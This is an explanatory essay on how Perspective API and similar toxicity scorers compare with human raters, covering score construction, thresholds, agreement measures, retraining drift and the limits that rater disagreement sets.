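# Do toxicity scores from Perspective and similar APIs approach human judgement as models improve?

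## What Perspective scores and what the assumption claims

Perspective is a free web service that scores written comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in February 2017 and will shut it down on 31 December 2026. A program sends the service a piece of text and gets back a number between 0 and 1. A higher number means a reader is more likely to find the text toxic. Newspapers have used these scores to sort reader comments, social scientists to measure how uncivil online argument has become, and AI companies to check how offensive their language models are. The scores are attractive because people can rate a few thousand comments by hand, but not a few hundred million.

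Conversation AI, the research effort behind Jigsaw's Perspective, advised against using the service for automated moderation because the models made "too many errors". The hope was that errors would become rarer as the technology improved, until a score was about as good as a person's judgement. The same hope applies to other toxicity scorers, meaning any model that gives a text a toxicity score or label. These include OpenAI's Moderation API, the open-source package Detoxify, and large language models prompted to give a rating.

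*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between the Conversation AI team and women targeted by Gamergate, a campaign of abuse in the video-game world. The team concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and this idea became part of the definition of toxicity. Another motive was to help newspapers moderate comments. Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, said that moderators at *The New York Times* reviewed an average of 11,000 comments a day, yet could open only about a tenth of articles to comment.

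Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day in February 2021. By then FACEIT, a gaming platform, was using the score to warn or ban players, with a human moderator to hear appeals, a use somewhat at odds with the early advice. A later page, Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, reports almost two billion uses a day by more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages. Jigsaw then announced Perspective's closure in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, saying that AI capabilities had evolved and demand for a standalone tool had fallen. It took no new users after February 2026 and offered no help with migration.

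### One comment, from rater to threshold

When Jigsaw sends out a comment such as "You are an idiot" for rating, crowd workers read it without the conversation around it and pick one of four answers: very toxic, toxic, not sure or not toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the rating form, on which workers also say whether the comment contains swear words, an insult, a threat or an attack on a group. Rieder and Skop report that at least ten workers rated each comment in the original training data, after Jigsaw had tested them on examples with known answers.

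Those answers then become a single number. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2023), which used Perspective to follow four years of German political talk on Twitter, describes it as the share of a comment's three to ten raters who called it toxic. If eight out of ten raters call "You are an idiot" toxic, its label is 0.8.

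A model learns to predict that label from the text alone. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe the current one, a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that reads raw bytes instead of words, so that misspellings and emoji do not fall outside its vocabulary. Jigsaw first trained it to fill gaps in web text and in some 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then trained the model on 38 million labelled records, with a heavy tilt towards English. During this second stage the computer compares the model's score *s* with the label *y* and computes a penalty:

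penalty = −*y* log *s* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)

The penalty is smallest when *s* equals *y*. For a comment with the label 0.8, a score of 0.8 is therefore penalised less than 0.5 or 1. When many similar comments have different labels, the best score is the average of those labels. Training therefore pushes the model towards predicting the share of potential readers who would call a comment toxic.

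When a website submits a comment, Perspective returns a forecast of the share of readers who would find it toxic, within a fraction of a second. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) reports an example from Jigsaw's documentation, in which "You are an idiot" may score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. On this reading, the score concerns how many readers would object, not how strongly, a point Rieder and Skop make explicitly. An obvious playground insult may therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half its readers miss.

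Toxicity is the main attribute, but the service can return several others. The attributes for insult, profanity, threat, sexually explicit content and identity attack (hostility to someone because of, say, race or religion) come from additional questions on the rating form. Severe toxicity uses the same ratings as toxicity but is meant to identify comments that raters would call very toxic. The experimental attributes, which include "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject", come from tags that *New York Times* moderators had attached to comments. They reflect one newspaper's idea of a good comment section, and most research ignores them.

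Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. On the rating form, however, a comment counts as "toxic" if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or if it is "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that this turns an "and" into an "or". A rude joke that keeps everyone in the thread laughing is therefore toxic by the form but not by the definition, and so is a courteous comment that drives people away by revealing the ending of a film. A rater in a hurry can tick "toxic" for rudeness alone, and the form has no instruction against it, although "otherwise" could be read as treating rudeness as just one way of driving people off, which would give the two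 texts the same meaning.

The clause about leaving raises a separate difficulty because it requires raters to guess how other people will behave. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that removing toxic posts from social media feeds makes users spend less time there, and that toxic conversations on Twitter grow larger and deeper than civil ones. This evidence is compatible with the definition, since one person may leave a quarrel while several others join it. But it means that a scorer could match its raters perfectly and still predict poorly who will leave.

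To count or hide toxic comments, users have to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. Jigsaw recommends 0.7 to 0.9 for research, according to *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech in comments on German newspaper sites. The study measured Perspective's F1, which combines how many hateful comments a scorer finds with how many of its flags are right, and has a best value of 1. F1 fell from 0.46 at a threshold of 0.38 to 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.8, so Perspective was nearly useless for finding hate speech at a threshold within Jigsaw's recommended range. Hate speech is different from toxicity, so we can infer little from this result about how well Perspective detects toxicity, but researchers often use it to look for things like hate speech.

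Studies therefore choose their cut-offs in different ways. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) lists several that used a cut-off of 0.8 on severe toxicity to pick out especially toxic texts. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) set its threshold more carefully. The researchers gave annotators Perspective's own definition, had them label a representative sample of tweets and tuned the threshold to fit those labels. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), large language models do the scoring with Perspective's definition in the prompt, so the definition will remain in use after the service ends. The cut-off is the one that agrees best with human labels on a set of development comments.

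### What researchers did with the scores

Hartmann and colleagues searched the literature and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen critique the tool. The other 223 divide by use as follows.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for comparison with other detectors | 83 |
| Evaluating the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |

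The first author sorted the papers by hand. When a language model repeated the sorting, its labels for type of use matched the hand labels in about 80% of cases, and the team changed only three labels after rechecking the disagreements. The borders between categories are evidently slightly blurred, but the broad division is clear enough. The 83 baseline papers test Perspective against human labels. The other 140, nearly two thirds of the total, use its scores as a measurement, so any error in the scores carries over into the findings.

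Even the baseline papers offer limited reassurance. Hartmann and colleagues observe that when a test set labels toxicity, the labels usually come from the same rating scheme that produced Perspective's training data. High agreement with those labels shows that the model has learned the scheme, but not that the scheme captures what people mean by toxicity.

Researchers who use the score as a measurement tool tend to justify it in a sentence or two. *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024) is typical in stating that Perspective "aligns well with human ratings" before moving on to its analysis. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) goes further and compares Perspective with other scorers, finding a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify and 0.72 with OpenAI's Moderation API. This is a useful check against results peculiar to one scorer, but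 it is weak evidence of agreement with human judgement, because scorers can share mistakes and Detoxify's developers trained it on data that Jigsaw had released for public competitions.

AI developers began using Perspective later. In *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data. Some developers therefore used the same scorer to filter a model's training text and to grade its output.

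### The assumption, stated precisely

The assumption dates from Google's launch post, where Google wrote that the technology was young but the models would "improve over time", since each new toxic comment and each user correction could help them score the next comment. Four years later, Jigsaw was still promising to retrain its models to become "even better at identifying toxicity".

The assumption is that, across a collection of texts, the average difference between the score and people's judgement shrinks as models improve, and that it shrinks enough for the score to replace human judgement. The first part can be true without the second, because a scorer can improve and still make errors too large for it to replace people.

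Which models are supposed to improve? On one reading it is the scorers. Jigsaw replaces an old model with a new one, or a researcher replaces Perspective with a large language model, and the new scores lie closer to human ratings of the same texts. To test this, one holds the texts fixed and changes the scorer. (Jigsaw complicated such tests by retraining Perspective without announcing every change, as *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) documents.)

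On the other reading, the models that improve are the language models whose output gets scored. Developers detoxify them by changing the model, its training data or its sampling so that it produces less toxic text. The reasoning is that a scorer has fewer chances to go wrong when there is less toxic text, so its scores can be trusted more. To test this, researchers would keep the scorer fixed and have people label the output of both older and newer language models. Evidence for one reading doesn't support the other, because a scorer could get steadily better on a fixed set of newspaper comments while agreeing less and less with people about what chatbots write.

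"Human judgement" can also mean several things. Let *q* be the share of people who would call a given text toxic, with *q* at 0.8 for the earlier example, "You are an idiot". Most benchmarks reduce the ratings to a majority label, which here is "toxic". Another target is one person's opinion. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* interprets the score this way, as the chance that a randomly chosen user would call the text toxic. A third is the judgement of a particular group, such as a forum's moderators or the people whom a slur targets. That group may have its own *q*, since Goyal and colleagues found that raters with different identities judge some comments differently.

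A score can move closer to one of these targets while moving further from another. Suppose that 80% of people would object to "You are an idiot", and that a new model scores it 0.99 where the old one scored it 0.8. Measured against the majority label, which counts as 1, the error falls from 0.2 to 0.01. As an estimate of the share of people who would object, the score has become worse. Anyone who says that scores are approaching human judgement therefore needs to specify whose judgement they mean, and in what form.

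### Measuring the gap on 100 comments

In this invented example, raters have labelled 100 comments, and a scorer has flagged every comment it scored above its threshold. The majority label counts as the correct answer.

| | Raters: toxic | Raters: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer: flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Scorer: not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Ten of the 100 comments are toxic, so the prevalence is 10%. The scorer flags eight of those ten, a true-positive rate of 80% (many papers call this recall). It also flags nine of the 90 harmless comments, a false-positive rate of 10%. Precision, the share of flagged comments that raters also call toxic, is only 47% (8 out of 17), even though both rates look respectable. A moderator who deleted every flagged comment would delete more harmless comments than toxic ones. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall,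 is 0.59.

Scorer and raters agree on 89 comments out of 100. That sounds impressive until one considers a scorer that never flags anything, which would agree with the raters on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the scorer flagged 17% of comments at random, it would agree with the raters on "toxic" 1.7% of the time (0.17 × 0.10) and on "not toxic" 74.7% of the time (0.83 × 0.90). Chance agreement is therefore 76.4%, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / 0.236, or about 0.53. The scorer that never flags anything has a kappa of 0. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings.

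All of these numbers change with the threshold, but AUC does not, because it uses only the order of the scores. Pairing each of the ten toxic comments with each of the 90 harmless ones gives 900 pairs, and AUC is the share of pairs in which the toxic comment has the higher score. If that happens in 855 pairs, the AUC is 0.95. Random scores would give 0.5. The table records only which side of the threshold each comment fell on, so its counts would fit any AUC from 0.72 to 0.98. A high AUC therefore does not show that a particular threshold works well.

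AUC also doesn't show whether scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. If they are, raters should judge 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 to be toxic. Halving every score would leave the order of the texts, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a comment that scored 0.8 would now score 0.4. Calibration matters whenever someone averages scores or reads one as a probability.

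Hartmann and colleagues dispute the reading in Jigsaw's example. According to technical documentation from 2017, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half not. Real collections are rarely so evenly split. In a balanced set, a well-calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that a comment is toxic. Among the 100 comments above, where harmless texts outnumber toxic ones nine to one, the same evidence gives odds of four to nine, or a probability of about 31%.

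Data from human raters are consistent with this. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) sorted comments into bands by Perspective score and compared each band with its own participants' ratings. The share of toxic comments rose steadily from band to band, but harmless comments outnumbered toxic ones in every band except the highest, where the two were about equally common. Part of the shortfall in toxic comments may come from the study's threshold for "toxic", a median rating of at least "moderately toxic", which may not match the one Perspective's raters used.

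## Tests against crowd raters, and what retraining changed

The best evidence that a scorer can stand in for human raters comes from *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), which slightly predates Perspective. Researchers at Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation wanted to know how common personal attacks were on English Wikipedia's discussion pages, which held 63 million comments written between 2004 and 2015. Having people read them all would have cost too much, so the researchers paid crowd workers to label about 116,000 comments, trained a classifier on those labels and used it to label the rest.

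The workers had to say whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, which is narrower than toxicity. At least ten workers judged each comment, and all had passed a short test. About a third of the comments were sampled at random, and a majority of workers saw an attack in 0.9% of these. The rest came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking people, and a majority saw an attack in 16.9% of those.

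The classifier was primitive by today's standards and used little more than the short strings of characters in a comment. The researchers trained it both on the majority label and on the share of workers who saw an attack. Training on the share worked better, even for predicting the majority label (AUC rose from 0.959 to 0.966 in the best design), presumably because the share distinguishes a comment that splits workers six to four from one that all ten condemn. Perspective's training on shares follows the same logic.

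### How many workers a classifier is worth

A classifier that agrees with people 90% of the time may be good or bad, depending on how often people agree with each other. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore measured both on the same comments. They took 8,000 comments, half from the random sample and half from blocked users, and collected 20 judgements on each. For each comment, they randomly assigned ten judgements to a "truth group", whose majority served as the correct answer, and drew a "prediction group" of one to ten workers from the rest. A prediction group's score was the share of its workers who saw an attack, so two out of three gave 0.67. The researchers measured how well the group scores and the classifier's scores each predicted the truth group's answers, and repeated the procedure 25 times with new random splits.

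| Who predicts | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 worker | 0.885 | 0.54 |
| 3 workers | 0.955 | 0.65 |
| 5 workers | 0.971 | 0.68 |
| 10 workers | 0.985 | 0.71 |
| Classifier | 0.972 | 0.66 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of comments by predicted score matches their ranking by the share of the truth group that saw an attack. The classifier matched five workers on AUC and fell between three and five on rank correlation. The researchers claimed only that it was as good as three. It did much better than one worker on both measures.

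The comparison slightly favors the classifier. A single worker can only answer yes or no, so many pairs of comments tie, and the AUC counts each tie as half a success. Three workers together can produce only four different scores. The classifier can return any number between 0 and 1, so it rarely ties. If the workers had rated comments from 0 to 100, small groups would probably have ranked them better.

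The same pool of crowd workers also supplied both the human predictions and the answers used to test them. Wulczyn and colleagues admitted knowing little about the study's 4,053 workers and warned that they might not see personal attacks as Wikipedia's own community does. The classifier therefore matched a handful of these anonymous workers at predicting the answers of ten others.

The classifier still made many individual errors despite its high AUC. The researchers turned scores into labels using a threshold of 0.425, where false alarms and missed attacks were equal in number. On random comments, precision and the true-positive rate were then both 0.63. In 10,000 such comments, the crowd workers would label about 91 as attacks and the classifier would also flag about 91, but only 57 comments would be in both groups. That is good enough for counting attacks, and the researchers checked that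 the totals were also accurate within separate years and for logged-in and anonymous authors. But a moderator who acted on individual flags would be wrong more than a third of the time, even though the false-positive rate was only 0.34%.

Perspective's own figures were just as high. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a study of how readily language models produce toxic text, cited an AUC of 0.97 for the version then in service. That version was a convolutional network, an older design that detects patterns in short stretches of text, and Jigsaw had trained it on comments from Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and other news sites.

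### What the 2022 model gained

Lees and colleagues then compared Jigsaw's new transformer with the models it was meant to replace, using the same texts for all of them. The figures below are for the larger of the new model's two versions, the one Jigsaw deployed.

| Test set | Measure | Older Perspective | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English comments sent to Perspective | AUC | 0.974 | 0.977 |
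| Russian comments sent to Perspective | AUC | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Jigsaw's public competition, six languages | AUC | 0.877 (without Turkish) | 0.937 |
| Competition comments that mix languages | AUC | 0.752 | 0.945 |
| Comments sent to Perspective that mix languages | AUC | 0.716 | 0.902 |
| Tweets with hate against women or immigrants | Macro F1 | 0.520 | 0.551 |

There was little room for improvement in English. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment, the older model put 26 in the wrong order and the new one 23. Results in Russian did not improve. The large gains came on comments that switch between languages, where the older service was at a disadvantage because it used a separate model for each language and did not support some of the languages in the test. Lees and colleagues therefore had to send these comments to the English model.

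A third model, which Jigsaw had built around a vocabulary from its own collection of comments, scored 0.982 in English, higher than the other two. Jigsaw still preferred the transformer, despite its slightly weaker performance in English, because one model could serve many languages fast enough for live use.

The new design also handled disguised words better. When the researchers replaced letters with lookalikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a", every model got worse, but a smaller version of the transformer performed best at every rate of substitution. Without substitutions, the models performed about equally well.

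The new model did worse on subtle hostility. On comments chosen to test for veiled toxicity, such as microaggressions, it reached an AUC of only 0.607 even after extra training on that task. An older open-source classifier scored 0.520, and guessing would give 0.5. People can recognise veiled toxicity as demeaning, but both models could barely tell it from harmless comments.

The tweets in the last row of the table were labelled outside Jigsaw, so they test whether the improvement extends to other people's labels. Macro F1, which averages the F1 for hateful tweets with the F1 for the others, rose by 0.031, a small improvement. An off-the-shelf multilingual model trained on the same Jigsaw data scored higher, at 0.577. The scores are low partly because the labels mark hate speech rather than toxicity.

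Users did not get all of these gains at once. On 9 December 2021, Jigsaw launched the transformer only for ten new languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Czech. Languages that Perspective already supported, such as English, stayed on their old models, and Jigsaw planned to move them to the transformer over time.

### What labels from the same scheme can hide

For most of the figures so far, the test labels come from the same rating scheme as the training data, a limitation Hartmann and colleagues raised about the baseline papers. Suppose a rating form told workers to mark all sarcasm as toxic. A model trained on their answers would flag "Well done, genius" between friends, and so would the workers who labelled the test set. The AUC could be perfect even though most readers would think the model and the workers were both wrong. A bigger model or more data would only bring the scores closer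 to the workers' labels.

Jigsaw had a similar problem, though the cause was the choice of comments rather than the form. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, an early Perspective model did well on its test data, and Jigsaw had even audited the raters' labels for accuracy. Users nevertheless found that the model gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned an identity. A second audit found that most of the training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model would learn to treat the terms themselves as signs of toxicity even if every label was right. A test set from the same source has the same imbalance, so treating the terms this way will mostly raise the model's test score.

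Labels from a different scheme can expose such faults, but they may also measure a different concept. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 score against human labels for political incivility never rose above 0.33 at any threshold. A politician can be uncivil without being toxic in Jigsaw's sense, so the low score reflects both Perspective's errors and the difference between the two concepts.

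None of these labels directly measures harm, since no rating form records whether a comment hurt anybody. Testing for harm would require data on what happened to the people targeted. Wulczyn and colleagues mention a Wikimedia survey in which 54% of those who had experienced harassment reported taking less part in the project where it happened. They also list the effect of an attack on a user's later contributions as a question for future work. Predicting such withdrawal would be evidence that a scorer measures harm, which a high AUC against crowd labels cannot provide.

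### Small checks by researchers who used the scores

Researchers who label some of their own data partly avoid this problem, because their raters don't just repeat Jigsaw's procedure on Jigsaw's comments. Several studies of language models include such a check, usually in a footnote or an appendix. In each of the three studies below, three of the paper's authors did the rating.

Gehman and colleagues judged the toxicity of 100 documents from the web and 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early language model. Their judgements agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the web documents, with a correlation of 0.83. On the GPT-2 texts, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. With only 100 texts in each set, the gap in agreement could be due to chance, but the fall in correlation is harder to explain that way. Perspective was trained on comments written by people, and these results were an early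 sign that it might match human judgement less closely on machine-written text.

*Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) studied how harmless questions can provoke chatbots into toxic replies, using Perspective with a threshold of 0.5 to judge toxicity. Three of the researchers labelled 950 questions and replies, and their labels agreed with Perspective's 92.9% of the time. But Perspective's precision was 0.53 and its true-positive rate 0.64 when measured against the three researchers' majority label.

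These numbers are consistent if the authors labelled about 73 of the 950 sentences toxic. Perspective would then have caught 47 of them, missed 26 and flagged 41 harmless ones. A scorer that never flagged anything would have agreed with the authors on 877 sentences, or 92.3%, so the headline figure is very weak evidence in Perspective's favour. Kappa is more informative. On the reconstructed counts, it is about 0.54 between Perspective and the majority label, compared with 0.63 among the authors themselves. By that measure, Perspective fell somewhat short of a human rater.

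Si and colleagues considered Perspective accurate enough for their purpose, which is debatable. Their attack got unfamiliar chatbots to give replies that Perspective rated toxic in roughly 3% to 11% of attempts. If the precision of 0.53 held there, people would have found nearly half of those replies harmless. Perspective also flagged a reply telling someone that a remark "just makes you look silly", which Si and colleagues did not consider toxic. It missed "i don't know a single black person who is successful", which is insulting but contains no rude words.

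The highest agreement with human raters is in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed models pictures that were nearly identical except for the race, gender or build of the person in them, then used Perspective to compare the toxicity of the models' 57 million descriptions. To check the scores, three authors labelled 50 responses, ten from each fifth of the scoring range. Fleiss' kappa among the three was 0.88. It stayed at 0.88 when Perspective was added as a fourth rater with a threshold of 0.3, so on this sample Perspective agreed with the three people as well as they agreed with each other.

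Howard and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.3, far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Jigsaw recommends for research. They report that it gave nearly perfect agreement on the 50 responses, but they chose the threshold using those same responses, so some of the match may come from fitting it to the sample. Only ten of the responses scored between 0.2 and 0.4, so the best threshold depends on a handful of texts. The sample also had a much larger share of high scores than the models' ordinary output, most of which was inoffensive, and this makes a high kappa easier to reach.

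In a second, more demanding check, the same team labelled another 50 responses, all of which mentioned that the person in the picture was Black. The authors' kappa among themselves barely changed, at 0.86, but it fell to 0.72 with Perspective included. Agreement between Perspective and the humans was lower still, because four raters form six pairs and three of those pairs consist of two people. If the human pairs average 0.86 and all six average 0.72, the pairs that include Perspective must average roughly 0.58.

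Howard and colleagues traced the disagreements to descriptions that combined the person's race with a weapon, such as one of a Black policewoman with a gun in her holster. Perspective flagged these and the authors did not. Part of the drop may have occurred simply because a threshold that suits one set of 50 texts usually suits the next set less well. The check also concerns yes-or-no labels at a threshold of 0.3, whereas the study's main measure of bias is the gap between the highest and lowest raw scores within a set of matching pictures, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

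Together, these checks are strong evidence that Perspective's scores are not noise. But the results vary widely, from a kappa of about 0.54 to one of 0.88, and the best result comes from the sample the researchers used to choose the threshold.

### Whether newer versions moved closer to people

By February 2023, Perspective's scores had changed enough to alter published findings. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* describes how four researchers used the service to rescore old, unchanged texts. These were mainly the roughly 100,000 sentence openings, or prompts, that Gehman and colleagues had taken from the web and scored before September 2020 to test language models.

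Perspective originally scored 21,744 prompts as toxic (above 0.5), but only 11,676 on rescoring. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The paper reports a net fall of 49%, which Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but the paper's own counts give 46%. Gehman and colleagues had selected 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the scoring range, but after rescoring the top quarter held only 5,228.

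The newer model must have ranked at least some texts differently, because some prompts rose above the threshold while others fell below it. If Jigsaw had only rescaled the scores, keeping the texts in the same order, prompts could have crossed the threshold in only one direction.

Were the new scores better? For one text, the answer depends on a simple condition. Let *a* be the old score, *b* the new one and *q*, as before, the share of people who would call the text toxic. The new score is closer to *q* only if *q* lies on the new score's side of the halfway point:

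halfway point = (*a* + *b*) / 2

The score for one prompt, which introduced the Indonesian football club Semen Padang, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The new score is closer to human judgement if fewer than 44% of readers, the midpoint between the two scores, would call the prompt toxic. That is clear without a survey, as it is for a sentence about arthropods whose score fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The score for "They have made assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60, which is an improvement only if more than 37% of people would call the sentence toxic. A survey would be needed to find out whether they would.

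These examples come from a list of the most extreme changes, where the old score was often absurd. Most of the 10,000 prompts are harder to judge. Many contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex", and their scores may have fallen because the new model stopped overrating innocent uses of these words, because it began to underrate some racist remarks, or both.

If people would call 20% of those 10,000 prompts toxic, the new version corrected 8,000 labels and spoiled 2,000, a clear improvement. It corrected only 3,000 and spoiled 7,000 if people would call 70% of them toxic. The scores would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires people to label the prompts. Labelling a random 200 would give the share that people call toxic to within about seven percentage points. The rescoring study did not collect such labels, so it shows that the scores changed a great deal, but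 not whether they improved.

Jigsaw's own tests cannot fill the gap, because AUC takes no account of how high the scores are. A rise in AUC from 0.974 to 0.977 is compatible with almost any change in the number of texts scoring above 0.5. The labels would also have to be recent. Slurs and coded insults come and go, which is one good reason to retrain a scorer, and a comparison with labels from 2016 could count a newer model's scores as errors when they reflect current usage.

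A change in Perspective's scores in either direction could upset a ranking of language models. The Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a public benchmark from Stanford University, had used Perspective to score the output of 37 models, each when it joined the list. Its operators did not rescore the earlier entries when Perspective changed. After about six months, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* rescored all of the output with a single version. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank as a result. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%. The models with the least toxic output hardly moved in the ranking.

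Research on detoxification had the same problem. One common measure takes the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations that a model writes for a prompt, and averages it over many prompts. For a method named UDDIA, this average was 0.332 in a paper only a few months old. When the researchers rescored it, the average was 0.236, and they found no announcement from Jigsaw explaining the difference. UDDIA's developers had taken the results for competing methods from an earlier paper, as is common. A new method can therefore score better than older ones without being any less toxic, simply because it was scored more recently. When the researchers scored all the methods with the same version, UDDIA compared less well with its competitors than it had on publication.

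They recommended that authors record the date of scoring, publish the texts and rescore everything before making a comparison. Benchmarks such as HELM should also keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A control set is a good way to detect that the scorer has changed. If people had labelled its texts, it could also be used to check whether the scorer had improved.

### The archive of 5.9 million scores

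Perspective can't be used to rescore texts after 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, which include collections of toxic and hateful comments as well as major benchmarks. The archive contains an identifier for each text, its scores and details of the query. It leaves out the texts, partly to respect the terms of the original datasets and partly to avoid spreading abuse. Anyone who wants to read them has to fetch them from their sources, and some social media posts may no longer be there.

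The archive is useful for research on agreement with people. Where a dataset comes with human labels, researchers can still compare them with the archived scores, try other thresholds and check calibration. They can also pay for new labels on texts that survive and test the final version of Perspective against them, which nobody did for the 2023 version. Developers of a successor can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. Where a dataset already included older scores, the archive adds later ones for the same texts, so part of the drift can still be measured.

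But the archive contains only scores, and the model that produced them will be gone. Nobody will be able to use it to score a new comment or the output of a new language model, so a benchmark that relies on Perspective can't score new entries the same way as old ones. Researchers also won't be able to change a word in a sentence to find out what drove its score. For versions that Jigsaw retired before the snapshot, the only remaining scores are those that somebody happened to save. Scores for long texts need particular care, because Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that its documentation does not mention. They have asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the instructions to raters. They advise using the archived scores only for comparison with past work, and using human labels wherever possible for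 new work.

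## Disagreement among raters and the limit it sets

People who rate comments for toxicity often disagree. When they do, no scorer can agree with all of them, which limits its measured agreement however much the model improves. The limit depends on which human answer the scorer is supposed to match.

### A comment that splits readers six to four

Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic, and a researcher asks five people chosen at random. At least three of the five will say "toxic", making it the majority label, 68.3% of the time (34.6% for exactly three, 25.9% for four and 7.8% for all five). The other 31.7% of panels would label the same comment "not toxic". Two such panels would therefore agree only 57% of the time (0.683 × 0.683 + 0.317 × 0.317).

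If a scorer estimates the 60% exactly but has to answer yes or no, its best answer is always "toxic". That matches the majority of a panel of five 68% of the time and a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. More training data would not raise these rates, because the only missing information is who will be asked.

| Human target | Agreement with the ideal scorer | Agreement with a second target of the same kind |
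|---|---|---|
| One random person | 60% | 52% |
| Majority of 5 people | 68% | 57% |
| Majority of 101 people | 98% | 96% |

The last column matters because a scorer can exceed the level of agreement between people, which researchers often treat as the upper limit. Two random people agree about this comment only 52% of the time, so a scorer that always gives the majority answer agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. Beating a single rater, as the Wikipedia classifier of Wulczyn and colleagues did, therefore doesn't require special skill at detecting toxicity.

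A panel of 101 raters gives a much more consistent label, and the ideal scorer matches it almost every time, but 40% of readers still disagree with it.

For a whole collection, the highest possible agreement with random individuals is the average over all texts of the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*. If 2% of people would object to each of 90 comments and 60% to each of another ten, the limit is 94% overall but only 60% on those ten, which are the comments a moderator would worry about.

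### Separating opinion from noise

Some disagreement is only noise, because raters misread comments, click the wrong button or change their minds. If it were all noise, the majority label would be the right answer. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to measure how much disagreement remains without the noise. They compared classifiers with each rater's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if asked about the same comment repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers.

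Their main test used a public Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, each labelled by four to ten people. It contains about 100,000 repeat labels, where someone had rated the same comment again. If a rater departs from the primary label with probability *p*, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

share of repeat answers that differ = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, 29% of repeat answers differed, so *p* is about 0.18. Slips pull the votes towards an even split, and the correction pushes them back:

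corrected share = (observed share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*)

When six out of ten raters vote a comment toxic, correcting for noise raises the toxic share to about 65%. Noise had made opinion look slightly more divided than it was, but about a third of raters still hold the opposite view.

Gordon and colleagues then tested a classifier based on a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition, along with a hypothetical "oracle" that always outputs the majority label.

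| Scorer | Compared with | AUC | Precision | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Classifier | Individuals' primary labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Oracle | Majority labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oracle | Individuals' primary labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The oracle's true-positive rate of 0.494 means that the majority outvoted about half of all settled "toxic" opinions. Its precision means that when the majority calls a comment toxic, 23% of raters disagree. The real classifier's precision could still improve a great deal, but predicting every majority label correctly would raise its AUC against individual raters by less than 0.01.

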